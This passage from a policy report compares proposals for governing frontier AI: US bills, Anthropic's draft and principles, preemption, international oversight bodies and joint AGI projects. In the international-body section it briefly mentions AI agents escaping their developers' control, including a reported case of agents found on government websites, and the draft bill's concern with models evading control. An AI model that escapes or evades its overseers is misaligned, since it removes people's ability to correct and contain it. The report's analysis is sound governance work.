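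The bill would also take effect slowly. If Congress passed it in March 2027, companies would not have to publish their frameworks until March 2028. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

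Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, also uses outside evaluators but controls them less. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. But Hashim thinks the draft's rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

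Six weeks later, Amodei outlined something much stronger. His five principles would require:

1. a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally;
2. mandatory testing by the government or evaluators it licenses, with power to block releases, training and internal use;
3. evaluators inside each company with roughly the access of an employee;
4. a waiting period before a much more capable model helps to build its successors;
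5. a limit on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, Amodei prefers to block models that become too capable for their safeguards rather than cap computing power. Parekh (2026) observes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that this, combined with the power to stop training, would be close to a licence to train.

In September 2026, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called on every country to impose liability, exclude unsafe companies from its market, halt the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself, and require licences both before development and before release. To get a licence, a company would have to guarantee that its system was controllable and safe. No company can honestly guarantee that for a model it hasn't trained yet, so regulators would have to either refuse every application for a licence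 to develop a model or accept less than a guarantee.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, is the strictest proposal. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban or the pause could face dissolution, and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would also ban AGI, with the same problems of definition as Miotti's treaty. One useful effect of the pause, perhaps unintended, is that AI companies would want the new agency to open as soon as possible.

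### Who could block a model

| Law or proposal | Who could block a model | On what grounds | Who would review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No regulator | None | Does not arise |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | EU courts |
| China's interim measures | Cyberspace Administration of China | The service fails its assessment or breaks the rules | Higher officials or courts, in principle |
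| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Presumably a higher court |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Presumably federal courts, afterwards |
| Amodei's outline | A government agency | Unacceptable risk to the public | Left to a "well-defined administrative process" |
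| Future of Life Institute | A licensing authority | The developer can't guarantee safety and control | Left open |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal agency | The model is superintelligent or lacks clearance | Left open in the sponsors' summary |

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set almost the same threshold for harm, but they could lead to opposite results for the same model. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Anthropic's draft puts it on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the dangers that would count under the draft are biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control.

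Suppose one of the largest developers has trained a model using 2×10^26 operations. An outside evaluator finds that it can break into power companies' control systems. Nobody is known to be planning an attack. The developer thinks its filters are good enough and wants to release the model on Friday.

According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the release. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the Secretary could argue that the ability to cause a blackout is a present risk even without a known attacker. The developer would probably have to obey the order before challenging it in court, because defying an emergency order could, according to PolicyRisk, bring a $10 million penalty and ten years in prison.

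Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. With no known attacker, the model would probably be released on Friday.

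Now suppose the developer had used only 5×10^25 operations. Anthropic's draft would still cover the model, because its threshold is 10^25. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't, because its threshold is 10^26, and officials could raise that number but not lower it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act, which has the stronger power to block, would therefore miss some of the models it ought to cover.

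Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, given what happened to Fable 5 in June. An official who can block a model overnight can also use that power to punish a company. Congress could let the Secretary suspend a model for two weeks and require a court to approve any longer suspension. That would stop Friday's release without giving one official the final decision.

### Whether federal law should override state law

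In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Supporters argue that frontier models are national products and that a company shouldn't have to follow dozens of different sets of rules. They also argue that, without preemption, Californian legislators end up making policy for people who can't vote for them. Bullock adds that serious controls on advanced AI would need far more staff, expertise and legal authority than any state has, so the federal government should start building that capacity now.

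Opponents fear that Congress would replace working state laws with something weaker and then not update it for years. Policy analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* warned that federal law could limit how strict state rules may be, when it should set a minimum. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier-AI laws before Congress did, and the federal bill borrows heavily from them.

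Early federal attempts to override state AI laws offered the states almost nothing in exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court, but an executive order can't repeal state laws.

The FRONTIER Act offers federal rules in return. It grew out of a wider bill, whose June draft would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought that courts might read this phrase broadly and that the draft as written would do more harm than good, but he would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced state rules on the same subjects. The July bill comes closer to that. According to BillTrack50, it would override state rules on those three subjects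 but not rules on consumer protection or the protection of minors. SB 27's waiting period might survive, because it doesn't concern transparency, audits or incidents.

Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June opposed overriding state law unless the federal law was at least as strong. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

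Whether a federal override of state AI laws is worth accepting depends on whether the federal rules can keep up with AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department write and update detailed regulations, and few states could do that equally well. But a state can lower an outdated compute threshold with an ordinary bill, while the FRONTIER Act would leave that change to Congress. An override that expired after three years would at least force Congress to review the law.

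### Whether leading companies are writing rules for themselves

Regulatory capture means bending a regulator or its rules to serve those it regulates. Two of Anthropic's critics accuse it of this for nearly opposite reasons. David Sacks thinks the company's rules would be so demanding that only rich laboratories could afford to comply. Hashim thinks Anthropic's October draft is too lenient and puts the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Exempting smaller companies would satisfy Sacks but not Hashim, who wants stronger duties for the leading companies.

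Even a sincere executive may be the wrong person to write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's worries about AI did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside monitors at Anthropic to bank supervisors, because banks listen to supervisors who are backed by serious government penalties.

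Legislators do need the companies' expertise, and Amodei's November outline would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which a company seeking only light regulation would be unlikely to propose. But limiting how fast all companies can develop AI could also protect whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect, and Anthropic is among the leaders.

The October draft and the November outline are hard to reconcile. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a court's permission to block a model, while the outline would let the government block one directly. Anthropic's head of federal affairs has said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and will change. The revised bill will be better evidence of what the company wants than the essay, because the bill could become law. Legislators could take the companies' advice on how to test a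 model, but write the penalties, the blocking power and the override themselves.

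## Choosing what an international oversight body does

National laws mostly apply only within a country's borders, so some proposals add an international body. They usually model it on an existing organisation, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The proposals are easier to judge if we start with the work the body would do, because different jobs need very different powers. A body needs scientists and an audience to report on AI risks, but it needs China's consent to inspect a data centre in Shanghai.

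### Sorting the possible functions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions. Four concern the technology itself: safety research, agreement about opportunities and risks, development of frontier AI, and wider access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The paper groups this work into four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a governance organisation, a partnership that would build or buy AI for countries without it, and a joint safety research project.

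LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, sorts 49 proposals into seven institutional models. It separates scientific agreement from political agreement, which is sensible because governments can accept that an AI model helps people make pathogens and still disagree about what to do. It also includes an institutional model for emergency response, which Ho and colleagues don't list as a separate function. Together, the two classifications contain six main jobs for an oversight body: building scientific consensus, setting standards, certifying national regulators, inspecting, responding to emergencies and sharing benefits.

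### What made older bodies work

The usual model for scientific consensus is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). For a recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues. Governments review the summary line by line, but any change must agree with the scientists' full report. Having approved the summary this way, governments find it hard to dismiss later.

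The IPCC's method needs a large public literature, which doesn't exist for the risks of the most advanced AI, partly because companies hold much of the evidence. LawAI also reports the objection that the IPCC came after almost two decades of international climate assessments. A full IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, which is too slow for AI. An AI panel needs to publish short, frequent reports and see companies' test results more than it needs to follow the IPCC's procedures.

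The favourite model for setting standards is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that writes safety standards and audits whether countries can enforce them. ICAO relies on its members to ground airlines because it can't do so itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the US can bar a country's airlines if that country falls short of ICAO standards, and that China accepts foreign crew licences only if the licences meet those standards.

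ICAO works because almost every government wants foreign aircraft to arrive safely, and because an aircraft needs permission to land. AI developers also have a reason to want common standards, since they would otherwise have to run different tests for every country. But a model can be downloaded across a border without anyone's permission. International standards also tend to take a long time to write. LawAI cites research showing that American and Chinese technical experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. A new body would therefore do better to start with a common way to run and report a hacking test than with a definition of acceptable risk.

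The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, shows how a small group can certify the regulators of other countries. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Its assessors check eleven practical outcomes as well as the wording of laws, and it publishes lists of countries that do badly. Foreign banks then treat customers in those countries as riskier, so a listing is costly even without a fine. In a similar system for AI, chip sellers and cloud providers could treat customers in listed countries as riskier, but governments would probably have to require it, since these companies earn money from every customer they accept.

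The IAEA goes further and sends its own inspectors. Nuclear material is physical, so they can compare a country's records with what is in its stores. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but not copies of a stolen model. A more serious difference is that the IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only civilian sites of their choosing. An AI agency would have to start with the US and China, the two countries best able to refuse.

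Nuclear accidents also provide a precedent for emergency response. Two days after a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only after that. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to give notice, directly or through the IAEA, of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Governments are less tempted to hide an accident when a neighbour's instruments may detect it. An escaped AI agent emits no radiation for others to detect, so an emergency body would mostly depend on companies to raise the alarm. Outsiders do sometimes notice an escaped agent, as Transluce did when it found OpenAI's agents on US government websites.

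Gavi, a partnership that includes governments, companies and charities, shares the benefits of vaccines by funding them for poorer countries and negotiating bulk prices. Unlike a measles vaccine, an AI model that helps a clinic may also help a hacker. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would achieve much where people lack the infrastructure or training to use AI. Still, sharing benefits gives countries without AI laboratories a reason to accept rules. The IAEA has both promoted nuclear energy and checked for weapons since it opened in 1957. An AI agency with a similar double mandate would have a reason to play down the dangers of the technology it promotes.

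### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would build an International AI Organization on the models of aviation, shipping and money-laundering control. It would certify countries, and leave each country to regulate its own companies. The full version has four steps:

1. The organisation works with national regulators to agree minimum standards for data centres, AI companies and regulators themselves.
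2. It certifies each country that has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell them advanced chips.
4. After a transition period, a country must apply these trade restrictions itself to keep its certificate.

The standards could require countries to license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Under these example thresholds, any data centre that could train a covered model within a month would need a licence, because 1,000 chips would take about 29 days to do 10^24 operations at the chip speed assumed earlier.

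Suppose Chile has a certificate and Argentina doesn't. An Argentine company that uses a locally trained model to design car parts could not sell those parts in Chile. Normally, each country would prefer others to bear the cost of punishing Argentina. Under the fourth step, Chile would lose its own certificate if it kept buying the parts, so it would have a selfish reason to enforce the rule. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

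The scheme also protects secrets, because American inspectors would visit American laboratories and the international staff would examine the regulator's work rather than the company's code. A country that couldn't afford its own inspectors could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, though its courts would still impose the penalties.

However, a customs officer can't tell which model designed a car part. Forestry deals with a similar problem by tracking certified wood through each company that handles it, but a design is harder to track than wood because it can be emailed to another country. Some importers would get away with false declarations, so the trade ban would work better against a chatbot sold openly than against a part designed with undisclosed help from a model.

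The threat would also work much better against Argentina than against the United States. If the US refused to join, the EU would have to ban ChatGPT, Claude and everything made with their help, at enormous cost to European businesses. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, others might follow and the strict version of the agreement could collapse. The US could also decline to join in the first place.

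Two other limits are more fundamental. First, the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could build a dangerous system in a military laboratory without losing its certificate. Second, the countries with the leading companies would inspect those companies themselves, so the most dangerous laboratories would get the least outside scrutiny. Self-inspection may be enough to reassure Norway about Canada, but it would not persuade the US that a Chinese regulator had told the truth about a laboratory in Beijing.

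### Combining inspections with control of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that could grow out of existing ones over years or decades.

National regulation would come first. Companies would initially have to notify their government before a training run above about 10^26 FLOP. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval before starting. Governments would also require better protection against theft, audit the largest data centres, and use independent tests to decide whether a risky model could be released.

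An International AI Agency would then align these national regimes. Like the IAEA, it would write standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits. It would start by comparing companies' published promises with what independent testers find, then try remote monitoring, and only later send people into data centres. Belfield acknowledges that this might take a long time, and points out that the IAEA got its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s.

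The third institution is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would refuse to sell large numbers of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country couldn't avoid the restriction for long by stockpiling, because chips go out of date quickly. A registry would track each chip from factory to data centre, and reports from six companies, including NVIDIA and TSMC, would be enough to start it. The rules would not affect ordinary electronics, since the chips they cover make up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

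Finally, the US, its allies and private companies would carry out frontier training runs in a public-private partnership. Access to chips is the main incentive in all four institutions. Companies that break national rules and countries that reject the agency's standards would lose their chip supply.

Belfield places this proposal and Trager and colleagues' certification scheme on a spectrum. An agency that monitored individual companies and data centres could catch a national regulator lying, but its staff might also learn trade secrets. The two designs could be combined. Certification would probably be enough for most countries, while those with frontier laboratories would also have to admit international inspectors.

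The plan depends heavily on frontier AI continuing to need enormous computing power. Belfield thought that by 2030 the largest training run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He accepted that big improvements in algorithms would greatly weaken the case. Most of this year's Claude models used too little computing to trigger even the first notification. Chips would still matter to a country that wanted to run thousands of experiments or serve millions of users, but controlling them could not guarantee that nobody trained a dangerous model on a modest cluster.

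The other difficulty is that, according to Belfield, the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of rivalry, fear of spying and Chinese anger over export controls. Such an agency could set good standards for its members, but it could not give either side in the most important race any assurance about what the other was doing. Belfield replies that current controls already deny China advanced chips, while the agreement would at least offer a way to regain access to them. That is reasonable, but China would have to accept inspections designed by its rivals to get chips it is learning to make itself.

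The Trump administration already uses chip controls, so the Secure Chips Agreement is the part of the plan closest to American policy. An international agency is much further from that policy. One risk is that governments will build only the part that restricts other countries.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Both the agency and the chip agreement borrow from nuclear history, as do many other proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons have one purpose while AI has thousands, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI research, and that experts disagree about the danger. AI also develops faster and less predictably than nuclear technology.

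Belfield answers three objections. The first is that countries don't agree on the danger. Belfield replies that major governments do see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that tests will produce better evidence. The second objection is that AI is intangible, to which Belfield replies that training requires expensive machines and a lot of electricity. Many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods on a comparable control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. The third objection is that the IAEA has failed, but Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful.

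The second answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because smaller training runs are harder to find. The record on the third is more mixed than either side suggests. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that IAEA inspectors missed, partly because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. Governments later gave the inspectors wider access. An AI agency might have less time to learn from a similar mistake.

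The failures of nuclear diplomacy may be more useful precedents than its successes. In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, as summarised by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China would see a chip agreement among American allies much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

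That illustrates Hatz's main point that we can learn from a comparison even where the two cases differ. Ignoring why the Baruch Plan failed would be a worse mistake than copying the IAEA's rulebook.

### The bodies that exist

| Body | Mandate | Members | Powers it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Cannot demand companies' data or tell governments what to do; excludes military AI |
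| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Let governments and others discuss AI policy | Open to all UN members | Cannot make binding rules |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Promote cooperation and global governance of AI | 29 founding countries, and others that signed later | No announced power to inspect or punish |
| International network of AI safety and security institutes | Improve and align methods of testing AI | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Cannot make a company hand over a model |

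The UN panel has worked much faster than the IPCC. It first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from AI science to the economy and human rights. It warns that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that scientists can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The report gives governments a shared starting point, but the panel can't demand companies' data, so it has to rely largely on what they choose to disclose.

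The UN AI panel's independence is already in dispute. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had links to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic. The report is based on one news outlet's own investigation, and a link to a donor doesn't prove that anyone changed a finding. But the panel relies almost entirely on its reputation to make governments listen. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies decline when they lose the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy. The panel also lacks American support, since the US was one of only two countries to vote against appointing its members.

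The World AI Cooperation Organisation is China's project. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026) adds that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, which brings the total to at least 34. China has not announced a budget.

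Under the agreement, the organisation should make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). This aim is too general to show whether the organisation will write standards, train officials or mainly help Chinese companies find customers. The organisation does give many countries without frontier laboratories a place in an AI body, which the American-led alternatives have mostly not done. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and said the next day that every nation needs "a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported.

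The institute network has the most technical experience. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the US. At the launch, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier training run. The members have since run joint tests on the same models to learn how language and test conditions affect the results. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

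Belfield hoped this network would grow into the International AI Agency. Its joint tests are a step in that direction, because institutes that measure a danger in the same way can later write a standard for it. But the network is not based on a treaty, and China is not a member. The US has not joined the organisation in Shanghai. Of the four bodies, only the UN's Global Dialogue is open to both governments.

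### One body or several

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for something like an IAEA for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observed that the search for a single institution had faded. It predicted a "regime complex" instead, in which several institutions overlap and none is in charge of the others. Climate policy works this way, with the IPCC for science, separate treaties for greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and separate funds for poorer countries.

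If oversight is divided among several bodies, each can have the members it needs. The whole world can take part in a scientific panel, while a handful of chip-making countries run export controls. Work can also begin without a treaty, and a dispute over inspections need not stop scientists from publishing a report. The argument for dividing the work is strong for AI because the US would almost certainly refuse to join a single body that did everything.

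But overlapping bodies can leave gaps or repeat one another's work, and countries can choose the one with the weakest requirements. For example, a country that failed an inspection by an American-led agency might get approval from the organisation in Shanghai and then buy Chinese chips. The Carnegie Endowment treats cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major powers fragmented its governance. AI governance could easily split in the same way between the institute network and the Shanghai organisation.

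The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, asked experts to judge several designs. Its survey had 229 respondents from 65 countries, whom it recruited largely through its own contacts. They could see the group's answers and revise their own. The models they rated for effectiveness included:

- a body run by governments, companies and others with help from specialised AI systems;
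- a UN agency for AGI that would share its work with existing agencies;
- a treaty placing the most powerful chips in computing centres under international supervision.

The survey's 229 respondents weren't a random sample, so small differences between the models' scores mean little. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. There were also only three or four respondents per country on average, far too few to represent national opinion. People who join such a survey probably take AGI more seriously than most officials do, and may be keener on new institutions. The survey is useful for finding designs and objections that a drafter might have missed, but it can't show which design would work, because nobody has yet tried any of them on AGI.

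Some of the six jobs are easier to separate than others. A scientific panel should be independent of any body that imposes restrictions, or governments will fight over its findings to avoid the consequences. Certification and chip controls need to stay closely connected, because a certificate matters little if a country can buy the same chips without one. Benefit-sharing could be kept separate from inspections or combined with them. A separate fund would have less reason to play down AI's dangers, but countries have more reason to let inspectors in if the same agency also offers help.

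## Deciding whether AGI should be developed jointly

Under an international inspectorate, the same companies would still build AGI. Some proposals would instead change who builds it or who owns the builders. Their main attraction is that rivals who become partners no longer have to cut corners to beat each other. But a single project with no comparable rival could hold more power than any company or government has today.

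### Four ways to organise development

Private companies could continue developing AGI under stricter regulation. Alternatively, one government could run a national project, a coalition of friendly states could run a shared one, or the UN could run one for the whole world.

| | Racing | Security of the models | Abuse of power | Speed | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated companies | Rules can slow it, but companies still compete | As good as the weakest company's, unless the state helps | Several companies hold power, with a government above them | Already under way | High |
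| One government's project | Ends at home, may get worse abroad | State-level protection, but a bigger target | Greatest danger, since one leader could control AGI | Fast once a government decides | Low, but a crisis could change that quickly |
| Coalition project | Ends among members, probably not with China | Strong protection, but more governments have access | Allies can block some decisions | Perhaps two years to set up | Low, because the US must agree to share control |
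| UN-led project | Could end most racing if China joined | Hardest, with staff from many countries | Widest say, including for authoritarian governments | Slowest | Very low |

The precedent for a national project is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It moved fast, but only a few members of Congress knew about it, and Harry Truman didn't learn the details until after he became president. AGI would help a leader escape oversight far more than a bomb would, because it could replace people who might refuse orders.

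In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that oligarchs should not control a technology as dangerous as AI. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government ownership and points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control. That history doesn't show that AI is safe in private hands. A better objection to nationalisation is that it would move power from a few executives to a few officials who also control the military.

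A UN project would be more legitimate than a coalition, but the US would have to give up much more control. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could handle rapid AI progress, has another reason to prefer a coalition of democracies. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if progress accelerated sharply, the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. This is weak evidence against a UN project, because people were asked about governing their own country rather than an AI laboratory.

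### Forethought's coalition project

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill describes a coalition project with nine founding members. The US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to the chip supply. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy shares, but only countries would vote.

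The US would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Later buyers could take another 23%. The remaining 10% would go to all countries that kept to the limits on training, whether or not they joined. They would share half of it equally and half according to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year and every country qualified, Kenya would receive about $600 million, or $11 per person. Iceland would receive about $265 million, or well over $600 per person. Countries that broke the limits would get nothing, and members would stop all AI-related trade with them.

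According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the voting rules are meant to give allies real influence over a few important decisions and let the US handle the rest. With 52% of the votes, the US could settle everyday questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to build into it, would need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block the US. But his draft treaty leaves out this requirement, so the US might get the remaining votes it needs from countries that depend on it for trade or defence.

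Other safeguards would make it harder for the US to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models' weights so that at least six founders would have to act together to unlock them. Shamir's secret sharing does this by hiding the key in a curve and giving each founder one point on it. Any six points are enough to reconstruct the curve and recover the key, while five reveal nothing about the key.

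However, a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controlled that computer might be able to copy them. MacAskill also doubts that the US would accept the kill switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy only those.

The scope of the monopoly is also unclear. MacAskill's summary describes a ban on all frontier training outside the project, but his draft treaty only requires permission for runs above 10^27 FLOP, and oversight to check that the resulting model can't do much to automate AI research. That threshold is ten times California's, and most of this year's Claude models fall below even California's. A company could therefore come close to AGI without needing permission, unless the project used its power to lower the threshold.

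In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that an international project should have a monopoly only on large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build and sell advanced models for uses such as forecasting or cancer screening, which would make them less likely to oppose the project. He compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work even though they can't list every kind of fraud. But writing software is both a large part of AI research and one of the main things AI companies sell, so the ban would cut into their most valuable business.

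MacAskill has become less sure that a joint project is a good idea. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he now thinks it more likely that AI-driven research will speed up progress only moderately, and that ordinary commercial pressure will solve alignment. He also worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research.

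### Intelsat and CERN

MacAskill modelled his plan on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In August 1962 the US Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a network with other countries. Two years later the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build the satellites.

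Each country's share of the votes depended on how much it was expected to use the network. The US started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The US could then win with only the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, which together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them.

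Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network reached every continent in 1969. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had made it less useful to rich countries.

Intelsat is good evidence that the US will share control of a strategic technology when it expects to benefit. In the 1960s, the US wanted to win over developing countries and prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. But Intelsat's members kept separate military satellites, and an AGI coalition's armed forces might want their own AI too. The US also expected its technical lead to shrink, so it lost little by promising to renegotiate. MacAskill's treaty includes a similar promise, for new arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI widened the American lead, the US would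 have much less reason to keep that promise.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shares control more equally. Twelve countries signed its convention in 1953, and it took effect in 1954. Richer members pay more, but each has one vote on the governing council. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. An AGI project could hardly make its results public too, since anyone could run a model whose weights it had published. CERN also works slowly by AI standards. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started up in 2008.

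Neither Intelsat nor CERN stopped outsiders from building rival systems. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, and the US built accelerators that competed with CERN's. These rivals did little harm, but a second AGI project might be dangerous, so a joint project would also need a ban on rivals and some way to enforce it.

### Whether pooling ends the race

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if all Western AGI development merged into a single project. Western companies would no longer race each other, though teams inside the project might compete for chips and credit. But the merger would also end some useful competition. Companies now publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals, and they have a reason to expose each other's failures.

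A joint Western project could either lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Suppose the leading American company would reach AGI in 24 months and a Chinese company in 30, a lead of six months. If pooling chips got the West there in 18 months, the lead would grow to a year, and the project could spend much of that year on safety. But if China pooled its own chips in response and reached AGI in 21 months, the lead would shrink to three months. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause just before reaching AGI.

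The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would attract more serious attacks. Governments could also give several companies the same help.

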